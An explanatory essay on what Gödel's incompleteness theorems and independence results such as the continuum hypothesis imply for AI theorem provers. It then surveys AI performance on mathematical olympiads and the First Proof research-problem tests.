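# What AI successes on open mathematical problems show about settling deep questions

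## Open, provable and independent statements

An open problem in mathematics is a precise statement that nobody yet knows how to prove or refute. Many open problems are merely hard, and sooner or later somebody finds a proof or refutation from the accepted axioms. Sometimes, though, neither a proof nor a refutation from those axioms exists. The standard example is the continuum hypothesis (CH), a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. Mathematicians have known this about CH since 1963.

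Since 2023, AI systems have progressed rapidly on problems that are merely hard, from olympiad questions for school pupils to problems that professionals had failed to solve for generations. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers. *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (The Innovation Insights, 2026) describes the independent checks that the proof soon passed. Whether AI could next settle questions like CH depends on what it would mean to answer them, which takes some logic to explain.

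### Axioms, proofs and models

A proof starts from axioms, statements that mathematicians accept without proof, and uses rules of logic to reach a conclusion. People write proofs in a natural language such as English, but logicians study them in a formal language. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (Freund, 2023) explains that "well-formed sentence" and "correct proof" have exact definitions in such a language. One formal language, first-order logic, suffices for essentially all of contemporary mathematics. A formal proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule, and a machine can check the list line by line.

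The rules are sound, which means that whatever they derive from some axioms holds in every structure where those axioms hold. Logicians call such a structure a model of the axioms. To show that a sentence has no proof, it is therefore enough to find one model in which it fails. *A beginner's guide to forcing* (Chow, 2007) gives an example from algebra. The axioms for a group do not imply that x·y always equals y·x, because in some groups the order matters (turning a book about two different axes, for instance). In other groups the order does not matter, so the axioms do not refute the sentence either, and it is independent of them.

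The standard axioms for mathematics as a whole are called ZFC, after Ernst Zermelo, Abraham Fraenkel and the axiom of choice. The axiom of choice lets one pick a member from every set in any collection of non-empty sets at once, and ZF is ZFC without it. ZFC has a single basic relation, membership of a set. *Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis* (Batzoglou, 2022) counts seven axioms and two templates. Each template yields one axiom for every formula, so the full list is infinite, but a program can generate it. Under one axiom, sets with the same members are equal. Another provides, for every set, a set that has all its subsets as members. Mathematicians can define numbers, functions and spaces as sets (0 is the empty set, 1 is the set whose only member is 0, and so on), and almost every theorem in the journals is then a theorem of ZFC.

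In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that in any such system, some true statements will never follow from the axioms (Wolchover, 2026, *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*). A century of failed attempts on an open problem is therefore what one would expect whether the problem is very hard or independent.

### Two independent statements

The earliest famous independent statement is Euclid's parallel postulate. In its modern form, it is that through a point off a given line there is exactly one line that never meets the given line. It seemed less obvious than Euclid's other postulates, and geometers tried for about two thousand years to derive it from them. In the nineteenth century János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky developed a geometry without it, and in 1868 Eugenio Beltrami gave a model in which the plane is the inside of a disc and the lines are its chords. The parallel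 postulate fails in this model because many chords through a point off a given chord never meet that chord. With suitable definitions of length and angle, Euclid's other postulates still hold, so they cannot imply the parallel postulate. They cannot refute it either, because it holds alongside them in the ordinary plane.

The continuum hypothesis (CH) says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers (the points of a line). Two sets have the same size if one can pair off their members with none left over. By this standard there are as many fractions as whole numbers, but Georg Cantor showed in the 1870s that there are more real numbers. Given any list of infinite decimals, one can write down a decimal that differs from the first in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on, so it is nowhere in the list. Cantor proposed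 CH in 1878, and David Hilbert made it the first of the 23 problems he set for mathematicians in 1900.

Han and van Doorn (2019), in *A formalization of forcing and the unprovability of the continuum hypothesis*, date Gödel's half of the answer to 1938 and Paul Cohen's to 1963. Gödel found a model of ZFC in which CH holds, so ZFC cannot refute CH. His model contains only "constructible" sets, which are defined in stages from sets already available, and this restriction leaves too few sets of real numbers for an intermediate size to appear. Cohen found a model in which CH fails, so ZFC cannot prove CH. Both results assume that ZFC is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything.

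Cohen's method, forcing, enlarges a model of set theory so that a chosen statement becomes true or false in it. Chow's outline starts with a model M that is countable from the outside, meaning that one could list all its sets. Such a model lacks most sets of whole numbers, which leaves room to add some. Cohen added so many that, by the measure of size inside M, they outnumber even the next infinite size above that of the whole numbers. A badly chosen set could encode information about M and make the axioms fail, so Cohen described the new sets only through finite pieces of information (this number is in, that one is out). He also made them "generic", meaning that they meet every requirement in M that any finite piece can be extended to meet. Each finite piece forces certain statements to hold in the enlarged model, which makes it possible to verify that all the ZFC axioms still hold there.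 The last step is to check that sizes that differed in M still differ in the enlarged model, which then has a size strictly between those of the whole numbers and the reals.

A proof of independence is a theorem like any other. Batzoglou describes Cohen's half of the proof that CH is independent of ZFC as a procedure that turns any supposed ZFC proof of CH into a ZFC proof of a contradiction. The procedure always finishes, and elementary arithmetic is enough to prove that it works.

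### Independent statements and undecidable problems

*Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012) distinguishes two mathematical uses of the word "undecidable". The first is independence, which is a relation between one statement and one system of axioms. The second is algorithmic undecidability, which applies to an infinite family of yes-or-no questions that no single algorithm answers correctly in every case. For example, no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof of this in 1970. A single yes-or-no question cannot be undecidable in the second sense, because either the program "print yes" or the program "print no" answers it correctly, even if nobody can tell which. So CH, though independent of ZFC, is not algorithmically undecidable.

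There is still a link. Suppose that ZFC could prove or refute every instance of some undecidable family, and that its answers were right. Then a program could generate the theorems of ZFC one after another until the answer to a given instance turned up, and this program would be the algorithm that does not exist. So some instances must be independent, and in fact infinitely many, because a program could store the answers to finitely many exceptions. One can even write such an instance down. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, constructed a simple computer with 7,910 internal states that ZFC cannot prove to run forever, although it presumably does. (Their argument assumes the consistency of a set theory somewhat stronger than ZFC.)

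The converse does not hold, because a decidable problem can also have true instances that ZFC cannot prove. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (Shiraishi, 2026) gives an example from quantum physics. The problem is to decide whether a grid of interacting particles has, at every grid size, a state that minimises all the local interaction energies at once. For any fixed number d of levels per particle, there is a cutoff size such that if the grid has such a state at the cutoff, it has one at every size, so an algorithm for the problem exists. Shiraishi also built a system that has this property exactly when ZFC is consistent, so ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove that the system has it. The two results are compatible because no algorithm computes the cutoff from d, and a correct algorithm can exist without a proof in ZFC that it is correct.

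### Statements about whole numbers

How much we can learn from a proof of independence depends on the logical form of the statement. Three forms matter here, each described using a "mechanical check", which is a calculation that always ends.

- A Σ⁰₁ statement has the form "some n passes a mechanical check". An example is the statement that a given program halts, where n is the number of steps it takes.
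- A Π⁰₁ statement has the form "every n passes". Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is of this kind.
- A Π⁰₂ statement has the form "for every m some n passes". The twin prime conjecture is an example: for every m there is a prime n greater than m such that n + 2 is also prime.

*Godel Diffeomorphisms* (2020) explains that the consistency of ZFC is a Π⁰₁ statement. Once proofs are coded as numbers, consistency means that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC.

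The Riemann hypothesis does not look like a Π⁰₁ statement. It concerns the zeta function, which begins as the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extends to nearly all complex numbers s, and it places every non-real zero of that function on the line where the real part of s is 1/2. Nothing there resembles a check on whole numbers. But Lagarias (2001), in *An Elementary Problem Equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis*, showed that it holds if and only if, for every whole number n ≥ 1,

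σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + exp(Hₙ) · log(Hₙ).

Here σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, and Hₙ is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

For n = 12, the divisors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, which add up to 28. H₁₂ is about 3.1032, its exponential about 22.27 and its logarithm about 1.1324, so the right-hand side is roughly 3.10 + 22.27 × 1.1324, or 28.32, and 12 narrowly satisfies the inequality. For 13, a prime, the comparison is between 14 and about 31. The inequality comes closest to failing for numbers with many small factors. In *On the Lagarias Inequality and Superabundant Numbers*, MacArevey (2026) proved that the smallest counterexample, if one exists, must have a larger ratio σ(n)/n than every smaller number, as 12 does.

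The equivalence relies on earlier work by Guy Robin. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, σ(n) is at most e^γ · n · log log n for every n ≥ 5041, where γ ≈ 0.577. The right-hand side of Lagarias's inequality is larger than this bound, so the inequality holds for those n, and a computer has checked the smaller ones. If the hypothesis is false, σ(n) exceeds Robin's bound infinitely often, by at least a constant times n · log log n / (log n)^β for some β below 1/2. Lagarias's right-hand side exceeds the same bound by at most 7n / log n. Because β is below 1/2, this is smaller than the excess of σ(n) when n is large enough, so Lagarias's inequality fails for some n.

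Exponentials and logarithms have endless decimals, so a program can compute the right-hand side only approximately. A violation at some n would still show up after finitely many decimals, so the program can treat each pair of a number n and a count of decimals as a single case to check. In 1976, Martin Davis, Matiyasevich and Julia Robinson avoided the need for approximation by reducing the hypothesis to an inequality between fractions, which a program can test exactly (Nayebi, 2023, *On the Riemann Hypothesis and Hilbert's Tenth Problem*).

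If a Π⁰₁ statement is false, some n fails the check, and the calculation for that n is a finite refutation. ZFC can reproduce any finite calculation, so it refutes every false Π⁰₁ statement, and any Π⁰₁ statement it cannot refute is true. A proof that the Riemann hypothesis is independent of ZFC would therefore also prove that it is true. *Thoughts on the Riemann Hypothesis* credits this observation to the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy and adds that a counterexample may be far too large for anyone to find. J. E. Littlewood disproved a conjecture of Gauss about the primes without producing a number at which it failed.

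This argument proves the statement only on the assumption that ZFC is consistent and that everything it proves about whole numbers is true. ZFC cannot prove this about itself, so, as Poonen explains, the argument is not a proof in ZFC of something ZFC cannot prove. Mathematicians who already rely on ZFC still have a good reason to believe the statement.

An independent Σ⁰₁ statement is false, because a true one could be proved by giving an example. Independence does not in general show whether a Π⁰₂ statement is true. For example, if the twin prime conjecture were false, there would be a last pair of twin primes, but no finite calculation could confirm that a given pair was the last.

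CH is even further from anything a calculation could test. A counterexample would be an infinite set of real numbers that no possible pairing matches with the whole numbers or with all the reals. In Chow's account of forcing, the models all contain the same whole numbers, but they differ in which sets of whole numbers exist and which infinite sets can be paired off. Enlarging a model by forcing can therefore turn CH from true to false while every arithmetical statement of the form Σ⁰₁, Π⁰₁ or Π⁰₂ keeps its truth value. The independence of CH is not evidence for or against its truth.

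### Three feats

Many recent AI results come with a Lean certificate, which is a proof written in the formal language Lean and checked step by step by a small program. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) points out that people still have to make sure the formal statement means what it should. *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (新智元, 2026) lists further checks for the Riemann hypothesis. The whole code had to compile, nobody could have altered a definition or added an extra axiom, and separately written checking programs had to accept the proof.

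A certificate of this kind can verify two of the three things people may mean by answering a deep question. One is deciding a statement, which means proving or refuting it from accepted axioms. The other is proving independence, which means proving that a given axiom system can neither prove nor refute the statement. Both are ordinary mathematics, and Han and van Doorn used Lean to check a model in which the continuum hypothesis (CH) fails.

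Settling an independent question means giving a good reason, beyond the accepted axioms, to believe the statement is true or false. For a Π⁰₁ statement, trust in ZFC together with a proof of independence is such a reason. Settling CH would take something new, most obviously a further axiom and an argument for accepting it. Lean could confirm that the axiom implies CH or its negation, but not that anyone should adopt the axiom. Set theorists have argued for axioms that imply CH and for axioms that imply its negation, and some doubt that CH has a single right answer.

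AI systems have decided statements that people could not. The question is how strongly that success, along with other evidence of their abilities, supports expecting them to settle questions such as CH.

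## What the incompleteness theorems imply for any machine prover

Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what any program, whatever its design, could prove even with unlimited time. They therefore apply to future AI systems as well as today's, and they may apply to human mathematicians too.

### From a program to a statement it never accepts

For any fixed program that reads mathematical statements and accepts some of them as proved, a second program can list every statement the first will ever accept. This holds even if the first program is a neural network with billions of parameters, because the parameters and the rules for running the network are a finite description that a computer follows. The second program runs the first on statement 1 for one second, then on statements 1 and 2 for two seconds each, then on statements 1 to 3 for three seconds each, and so on, and writes down every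 statement the first accepts. It misses none of them, even if the first program runs forever on some statements.

A system that people keep retraining is not a fixed program in this sense. The argument still applies to the system as it stands on a given day, or to the system together with its surroundings if those also behave like a program.

The next step is to treat the accepted statements as axioms and add whatever follows from them by logic. A program can list these consequences too. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, notes that the statements provable in a formal system are exactly those that some idealised computer can output. A theorem about all formal systems therefore also applies to all programs.

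Call the resulting theory F. Gödel's first theorem requires F to be consistent and to contain some arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* lists seven axioms about adding one, addition and multiplication that are enough. A few useful theories contain less, such as a standard formal version of Euclidean geometry, in which Alfred Tarski showed that a program can decide every statement. The theory used by a prover meant for mathematics as a whole will contain enough arithmetic.

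Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that "x codes a proof in F of the sentence with code y" became a relation between numbers that a mechanical check can test. He then constructed a sentence G for which F proves:

G is true if and only if no number codes a proof of G in F.

If F proved G, some number would code the proof, and F could prove this by calculation. By the equivalence, F would also refute G, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore does not prove G, so no number codes a proof of G, and G is true. F does not refute G either, provided that it proves no false Σ⁰₁ statement. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser modified G so that consistency alone is enough.

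Most of this reasoning can be formalized in F, so F can prove the statement "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G, which is impossible if F is consistent. Gödel's second theorem therefore says that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

The theorem applies only to a consistent set of statements, and a language model that sometimes produces false statements may well produce contradictory ones too. The theorem still applies to the statements whose proofs pass a consistent proof checker.

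### What the first theorem does not show

Written out in full, G is an enormous formula, and nothing in the proof connects it with any problem that mathematicians had already asked about. Finding natural examples took separate work. One concerns the sequences that Reuben Goodstein studied in 1944. The first step writes a number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way, then replaces every 2 by a 3 and subtracts 1. The next step replaces every 3 by a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4 = 2², it goes to 3³ − 1 = 26, then 41 and 60, and keeps growing for an extremely long time. Goodstein proved that every such sequence nevertheless ends at 0. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axiom system for whole numbers, cannot prove this.

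Mathematicians had a proof of Goodstein's theorem for 38 years before they learned that the theorem cannot be proved in PA, though it can be in ZFC. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that incompleteness is always relative to a particular system, and that any statement one system cannot prove can be proved in another, if only because the other has it as an axiom.

Gödel's theorem also does not limit how fast a system can find proofs. It is compatible with a system that finds, in one afternoon, a proof or refutation of every open problem that has one in ZFC, and with a system that never gets beyond school arithmetic. The theorem applies to human mathematicians too if some program could output exactly what they are able to prove, in which case there is a true statement that they will never prove.

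### What Lean can certify

Many AI provers write their proofs in Lean, whose logic has a fixed and well-understood strength. Mario Carneiro compared it with set theory in his 2019 thesis and summarised the result in an online discussion (Huỳnh and Carneiro, 2021). Lean's logic is equiconsistent with ZFC plus, for every whole number n, an axiom that there are n inaccessible cardinals. An inaccessible cardinal is an uncountable size that cannot be reached from smaller ones, either by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. ZFC cannot prove that one exists, so the assumption that one does is a modest large cardinal axiom.

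"Equiconsistent" means only that if either theory is free of contradiction, so is the other. Bresolin and Mamino, in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, explain why this is a weak guarantee. ZFC is equiconsistent with the theory "ZFC, and ZFC is inconsistent", but nobody should believe everything the second theory proves. They therefore proved the stronger result that Lean and the extended set theory prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. For one direction, they used Benjamin Werner's model of set theory inside the type of logic Lean uses, and checked that its whole numbers match Lean's. For the other, they used Carneiro's model of Lean's logic inside set theory. Their result covers all Σ⁰₁, Π⁰₁ and Π⁰₂ statements, so if someone proved the twin prime conjecture in Lean, the extended set theory would prove it too.

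Lean is thus somewhat stronger than ZFC. It can construct a model of ZFC and so prove that ZFC is consistent, which ZFC itself cannot do. It could also prove that Shiraishi's particle system has a certain property, since the system has it exactly when ZFC is consistent. But Lean has Gödel sentences of its own. Its extra strength also does not settle the continuum hypothesis (CH), which lies outside Bresolin and Mamino's theorem because it concerns arbitrary sets of real numbers. Carneiro noted in another online exchange (Carneiro and Paz, 2024) that CH is independent of Lean's logic even with Lean's three standard axioms included.

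Better search cannot produce a proof or refutation of CH in Lean. Given unlimited time, a very simple program could find every theorem that Lean can prove by running Lean's checker on all strings of symbols in order of length. Alan Turing described this kind of search in 1939 in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* and remarked that in it "ingenuity is replaced by patience". A capable AI system may find in an hour a proof that the simple program would not reach in the lifetime of the universe, but the simple program would eventually reach every proof the AI finds, and it would never reach a proof or refutation of CH, since neither exists in Lean.

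All this assumes that the checking program implements the logic correctly, since a bug could make it accept a false statement. *Lean4Lean*, a project to verify Lean's checker in Lean, records that nobody reported such a bug in the core of the previous version, Lean 3, during its whole release history.

### Adding axioms

The obvious response is to add axioms. If F is consistent, adding the statement that F is consistent produces a new theory that proves G, the sentence F could not prove. Mathematicians already have a natural series of stronger systems. As Koellner describes, PA cannot prove its own consistency, but second-order arithmetic, which also has axioms for sets of whole numbers, can prove that PA is consistent. Third-order arithmetic proves the consistency of second-order arithmetic, and the series continues up through set theory.

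A machine could move up this series too. But if it adds its axioms by a fixed rule, the machine and the rule together are again a fixed program. One can list everything that program will ever accept and construct a Gödel sentence for the whole list. The machine could escape the theorem only if no program determined its choice of axioms.

In a 1939 paper, Turing investigated how far such a series could go. He started with a system L and formed a stronger system L₁, then L₂, and so on. Combining all the finite stages gave a system L_ω, from which he formed L_ω₊₁. The labels are ordinals, which continue counting past the whole numbers. The ordinal ω comes after all the whole numbers, and ω + 1 comes next. Turing asked whether every true statement of a suitable kind would have a proof at some stage.

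For Π⁰₁ statements the answer is yes, but only because of a trick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* points out that the trick works even without the infinite series. Take Goldbach's conjecture, and write a program that lists the axioms of PA while testing the even numbers one by one. If it ever finds an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, it adds "0 = 1" to its list of axioms. Now consider this new axiom:

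The theory whose axioms this program lists is consistent.

PA can prove that if Goldbach's conjecture is false, the program will find a counterexample and the theory it lists will be inconsistent. PA plus the new axiom therefore proves Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture is true, the program never adds "0 = 1", so it lists exactly the axioms of PA, and the new axiom is just an unusual way to state that PA is consistent. But nobody can know that the program lists only the axioms of PA without first knowing that the conjecture is true.

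Turing's own proof uses the same trick at stage ω. That stage has infinitely many axioms, so a program has to specify them, and many different programs list the same ones. For any true Π⁰₁ statement, Turing could choose the program so that stage ω + 1 proves it. He called this result "of no value". If Fermat's last theorem, then unproved, was true, such a system would prove it, but accepting the system's label as a genuine ordinal would already mean assuming the theorem.

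Turing also hoped to reach Π⁰₂ statements by adding stronger axioms at each stage, namely reflection axioms of the form "if F proves A, then A" for each sentence A. These were too weak, because everything they yield already follows from the starting theory together with the true Π⁰₁ statements. In 1962 Solomon Feferman showed that slightly stronger axioms, of the form "for every n, if F proves A(n), then A(n)", are enough. By adding these repeatedly, starting from PA, one can prove every true statement of arithmetic, however many times "for every" and "some" alternate in it. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, gave simpler proofs and worked out how long the series has to be. For example, if the twin prime conjecture is true, a series of length ω + 1 is enough to prove it.

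Feferman's theorem does not abolish incompleteness for arithmetic, although it appears to. As with Turing's theorem, finding the right series for a given statement is at least as hard as finding out whether the statement is true. There are also single paths through the ordinals that eventually lead to proofs of every arithmetical truth, but *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) explains that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the set of all arithmetical truths.

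Turing concluded that one cannot eliminate intuition, by which he meant spontaneous judgments that do not result from conscious reasoning. He contrasted it with ingenuity, which is skill in arranging the steps of an argument so that each is hard to doubt. In a fixed formal system, ingenuity means choosing useful steps. In Turing's series of systems, recognising that a label really stands for an ordinal requires intuition. By this division, an AI system that finds a long proof in Lean shows ingenuity, and Lean's designers have already supplied the intuition by choosing its axioms.

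Even perfect intuition about whole numbers would not settle CH. The axioms that Turing and Feferman added are arithmetical statements, and forcing does not change the truth values of such statements. CH therefore remains independent of ZFC even when any collection of true arithmetical axioms is added. In a short digression in his paper, Turing proved that a version of CH for computable sequences is false, but he wrote that results of this kind have "no real relevance" to CH itself.

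### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel discussed whether human mathematicians have an intuition that machines lack. He argued only that either the human mind surpasses every machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole numbers that no human proof could ever solve, or possibly both.

Koellner reasons about K, the set of all statements that an idealised human mathematician with unlimited time could prove. Everything in K is assumed to be true. Suppose that some program outputs exactly the statements in K. Then, by the first incompleteness theorem, some true arithmetical statement is not in K. Its negation is false, so that is not in K either. The idealised mathematician can therefore neither prove nor disprove the statement, which makes the question of its truth absolutely unsolvable. So if there are no absolutely unsolvable problems of this kind, no program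 outputs exactly K.

Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable, but he claimed to have proved only the disjunction. To see whether one could prove more, Koellner uses a formal system with explicit axioms for truth and for K. The axioms deliberately favour the human side by granting the idealised mind knowledge of every truth of pure logic, most of which are too long for any real person to read. William Reinhardt proved that Gödel's disjunction follows from these axioms. He also proved that they are consistent with the mind being equivalent to a program, so they cannot establish that it surpasses every machine. Timothy Carlson later proved that the mind could even know that it was equivalent to some program, though Koellner notes that it could not know which one.

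### The Lucas–Penrose argument

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* presents it as a challenge in which someone proposes that the human mind is a machine corresponding to a formal system S. Lucas constructs the Gödel sentence for S, which the machine cannot prove but which, he says, we can see is true. He concludes that the mind is not that machine. Adding the sentence to S does not defeat the argument, because the enlarged system has a new Gödel sentence, and Lucas can repeat the argument with that one.

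The standard reply, which goes back to Hilary Putnam, is that we can see only that if S is consistent, the sentence is true. The machine can prove this conditional too. To do better than the machine, we would have to know that S is consistent, and there is no reason to think we would know this for a system complicated enough to match a human mind. Lucas answered that people correct their contradictions when they notice them, which a truly inconsistent machine would not do, and that we may have to assume our own consistency to think at all. But that assumption could be false even if we have to make it.

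Koellner uses the system consisting of PA and the Riemann hypothesis to show how much Lucas and Penrose's argument takes for granted. Since the hypothesis is equivalent to a Π⁰₁ statement, PA would refute it if it were false, so the system is consistent exactly when the hypothesis is true. When Koellner published the example in 2018, nobody knew whether the system was consistent. An AI-assisted proof settled the question in November 2026 and, The Innovation Insights reported, passed independent checks. If people could just see whether a system is consistent, they wouldn't have needed that proof. They would also already have an ability that no program has, which is what the argument is supposed to establish.

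Paul Benacerraf raised another difficulty in 1967, which is that even if the mind is a machine, its program may be so complicated that nobody could write down its Gödel sentence. Lucas replied that other mathematicians, and even computers, could help. Penrose published a more elaborate argument in 1994, which relies on a notion of truth that applies to statements about truth. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner found a natural formal system for such reasoning and showed that Penrose's argument is invalid in it. Gödel's disjunction is provable in that system, but neither half of it can be proved or refuted there.

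These failures mean that nobody has shown from Gödel's theorems that human mathematicians have any advantage over AI systems, though the failures do not show that minds are machines. The debate is also about idealised minds and machines with unlimited time. A real mathematician produces only finitely many proofs in a lifetime and, as one critic of Lucas pointed out, a machine could in principle reproduce any finite list.

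### What theory leaves to observation

The incompleteness theorems do not prevent a program from accepting CH. ZFC with CH added as an axiom is consistent if ZFC is, and a simple program can list its theorems, which include CH. An equally simple program can list the theorems of ZFC with the negation of CH added. Neither program provides a reason to prefer its extra axiom, and the incompleteness theorems do not determine whether an AI system could find a good reason.

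An exhaustive search will eventually find any proof that exists, but theory does not predict how long a more intelligent search will take on the problems mathematicians care about. Independence results are ordinary theorems, so the same is true of their proofs. In both cases, we can only learn what AI systems can do by looking at what they have done. Successes inside ZFC or Lean are direct evidence of a system's ability to search for proofs. Evidence of its ability to choose axioms would have to come mainly from the reasons it can give for principles that its current axioms do not imply.

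## Olympiad provers, research tests and program search

Some evidence about AI in mathematics is easy to score. Someone already knows the answers in a contest or a test built from unpublished research, and a second program checks every attempt in a program search. These cases leave little doubt about what a system achieved, but they include only questions for which someone could prepare an answer or a checking program in advance.

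### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school pupils six problems over two days, worth 7 points each. Contestants have to write out full proofs, so a lucky guess earns little. In 2024, two systems from Google DeepMind came close to the level of the best contestants. Newer systems have overtaken both, but the 2024 designs make it easy to see where a mathematical AI gets its feedback.

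AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind published in January 2024, combined a deduction engine with a language model. The engine applied a fixed list of geometric rules to the given facts and recorded everything that followed. Suppose a triangle ABC has AB = AC and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. A standard proof adds the midpoint D of BC. The triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and the two angles are equal. The engine could make these deductions once D was in the diagram, but it never introduced new points itself. Whenever it ran out of deductions, the language model proposed a new point or line, and the engine started again with the larger diagram.

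Few human proofs exist in a form such a model can learn from, so DeepMind made its own examples. It generated random diagrams, used the engine to derive facts about them, and traced each fact back to the points its proof needed. If a proof used a point that the fact itself did not mention, that point became an example of a useful addition. This produced about 100 million artificial theorems with proofs. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past olympiad geometry problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier program.

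AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in July 2024, worked in Lean and was not limited to geometry. A language model first translated about a million problems from ordinary language into tens of millions of Lean statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but this did little harm because they were still precise statements to practise on. AlphaProof searched step by step for a proof or disproof of each statement. When Lean accepted one, reinforcement learning made the system more likely to choose the steps that had worked, and the improved system could then prove harder statements. On the most difficult olympiad problems, it kept training during the attempt, using variants of the problem that it had generated.

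To train on a problem, AlphaProof needed only Lean's check of its own attempted proofs, not a human solution. A computer can run any number of these checks.

At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof and a second version of AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved completely. They scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal, and made no progress on the other two problems, both in combinatorics. People had first translated the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

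### Gold medals and perfect scores

A year later, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote the proofs in ordinary language. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming Google DeepMind's score and saying that the graders found its solutions clear and precise. OpenAI used a general-purpose reasoning model, according to its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026).

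Publicly available models did worse. *MathArena* (2025) tests models on newly released competitions, so that the answers cannot be in their training data, and the models it tested scored below 40% on the same olympiad. Even so, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argued that the gold medals should not have surprised anyone, because models from several months earlier already seemed to have most of the abilities such contest problems required, and small improvements were enough to bring them out.

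In July 2026, AI systems reached the maximum Olympiad score of 42 points. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote (also called Xiaohongshu), had solved all six problems. Huawei announced a perfect score for its system Celia in the same week. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got a perfect score, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). RedNote said the rules forbade human intervention and that it had sent its solutions to the organisers for grading. The investor Deedy Das then gave the problems to four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each.

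Every olympiad problem has a proof that the committee has read and that a talented teenager can find in a few hours with school mathematics. A contestant who is stuck knows that the attempt is at fault and never has to wonder whether the statement is independent of the axioms, but researchers have no such assurance. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that the 2025 results shocked mathematicians with how good the models had become, but that solving puzzles with known answers was not necessarily much evidence about open questions.

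### First Proof

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, narrows this gap. Its problems come from current research and have already been solved, unlike the open problems that Paul Erdős left behind. The solutions are unpublished, so no model can have learned them.

In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released the first ten questions of *First Proof* (2026). Each had come up in their own work, and they kept the answers encrypted while anyone could try the questions on an AI system. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and judged that at least five of its proofs were probably correct. OpenAI had also believed the proof for Problem 2, but withdrew the claim after experts commented. Its staff had sometimes suggested strategies that looked fruitful in earlier attempts, and for some problems they picked the best of several proofs, so the result does not measure what the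 model could do alone. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, estimated in an interview with Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, that entrants had solved about six to eight problems in total, but nobody had formally graded the answers.

For the second round, in June 2026, the organisers controlled the whole process. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, asked mathematicians for problems that needed a nonstandard idea and had a complete, unpublished proof of at most eight pages. Before the test, each contributor recorded how novel and difficult the proof was. Contributors also tried their problems on several public models, with a 30-minute limit and through a service that stored nothing. The organisers dropped two candidates because their answers followed quickly from published work. None of the public models solved any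 of the ten remaining problems, so the final set was harder for AI than a random sample of such problems would have been.

Four systems took part. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received a single prompt for each problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and check and combine its outputs. First Proof ran all four itself and allowed each 24 hours for the ten problems, with no human help. Thirty specialists graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them, and each solution had at least two readers. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor only if the referee was confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it without further review.

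Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil, a harness built mainly at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, produced passing solutions to six and gave no answer to another because of a technical failure. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a harness from UCLA each produced passing solutions to five. Momus, a harness from Princeton whose run also had technical faults, produced one.

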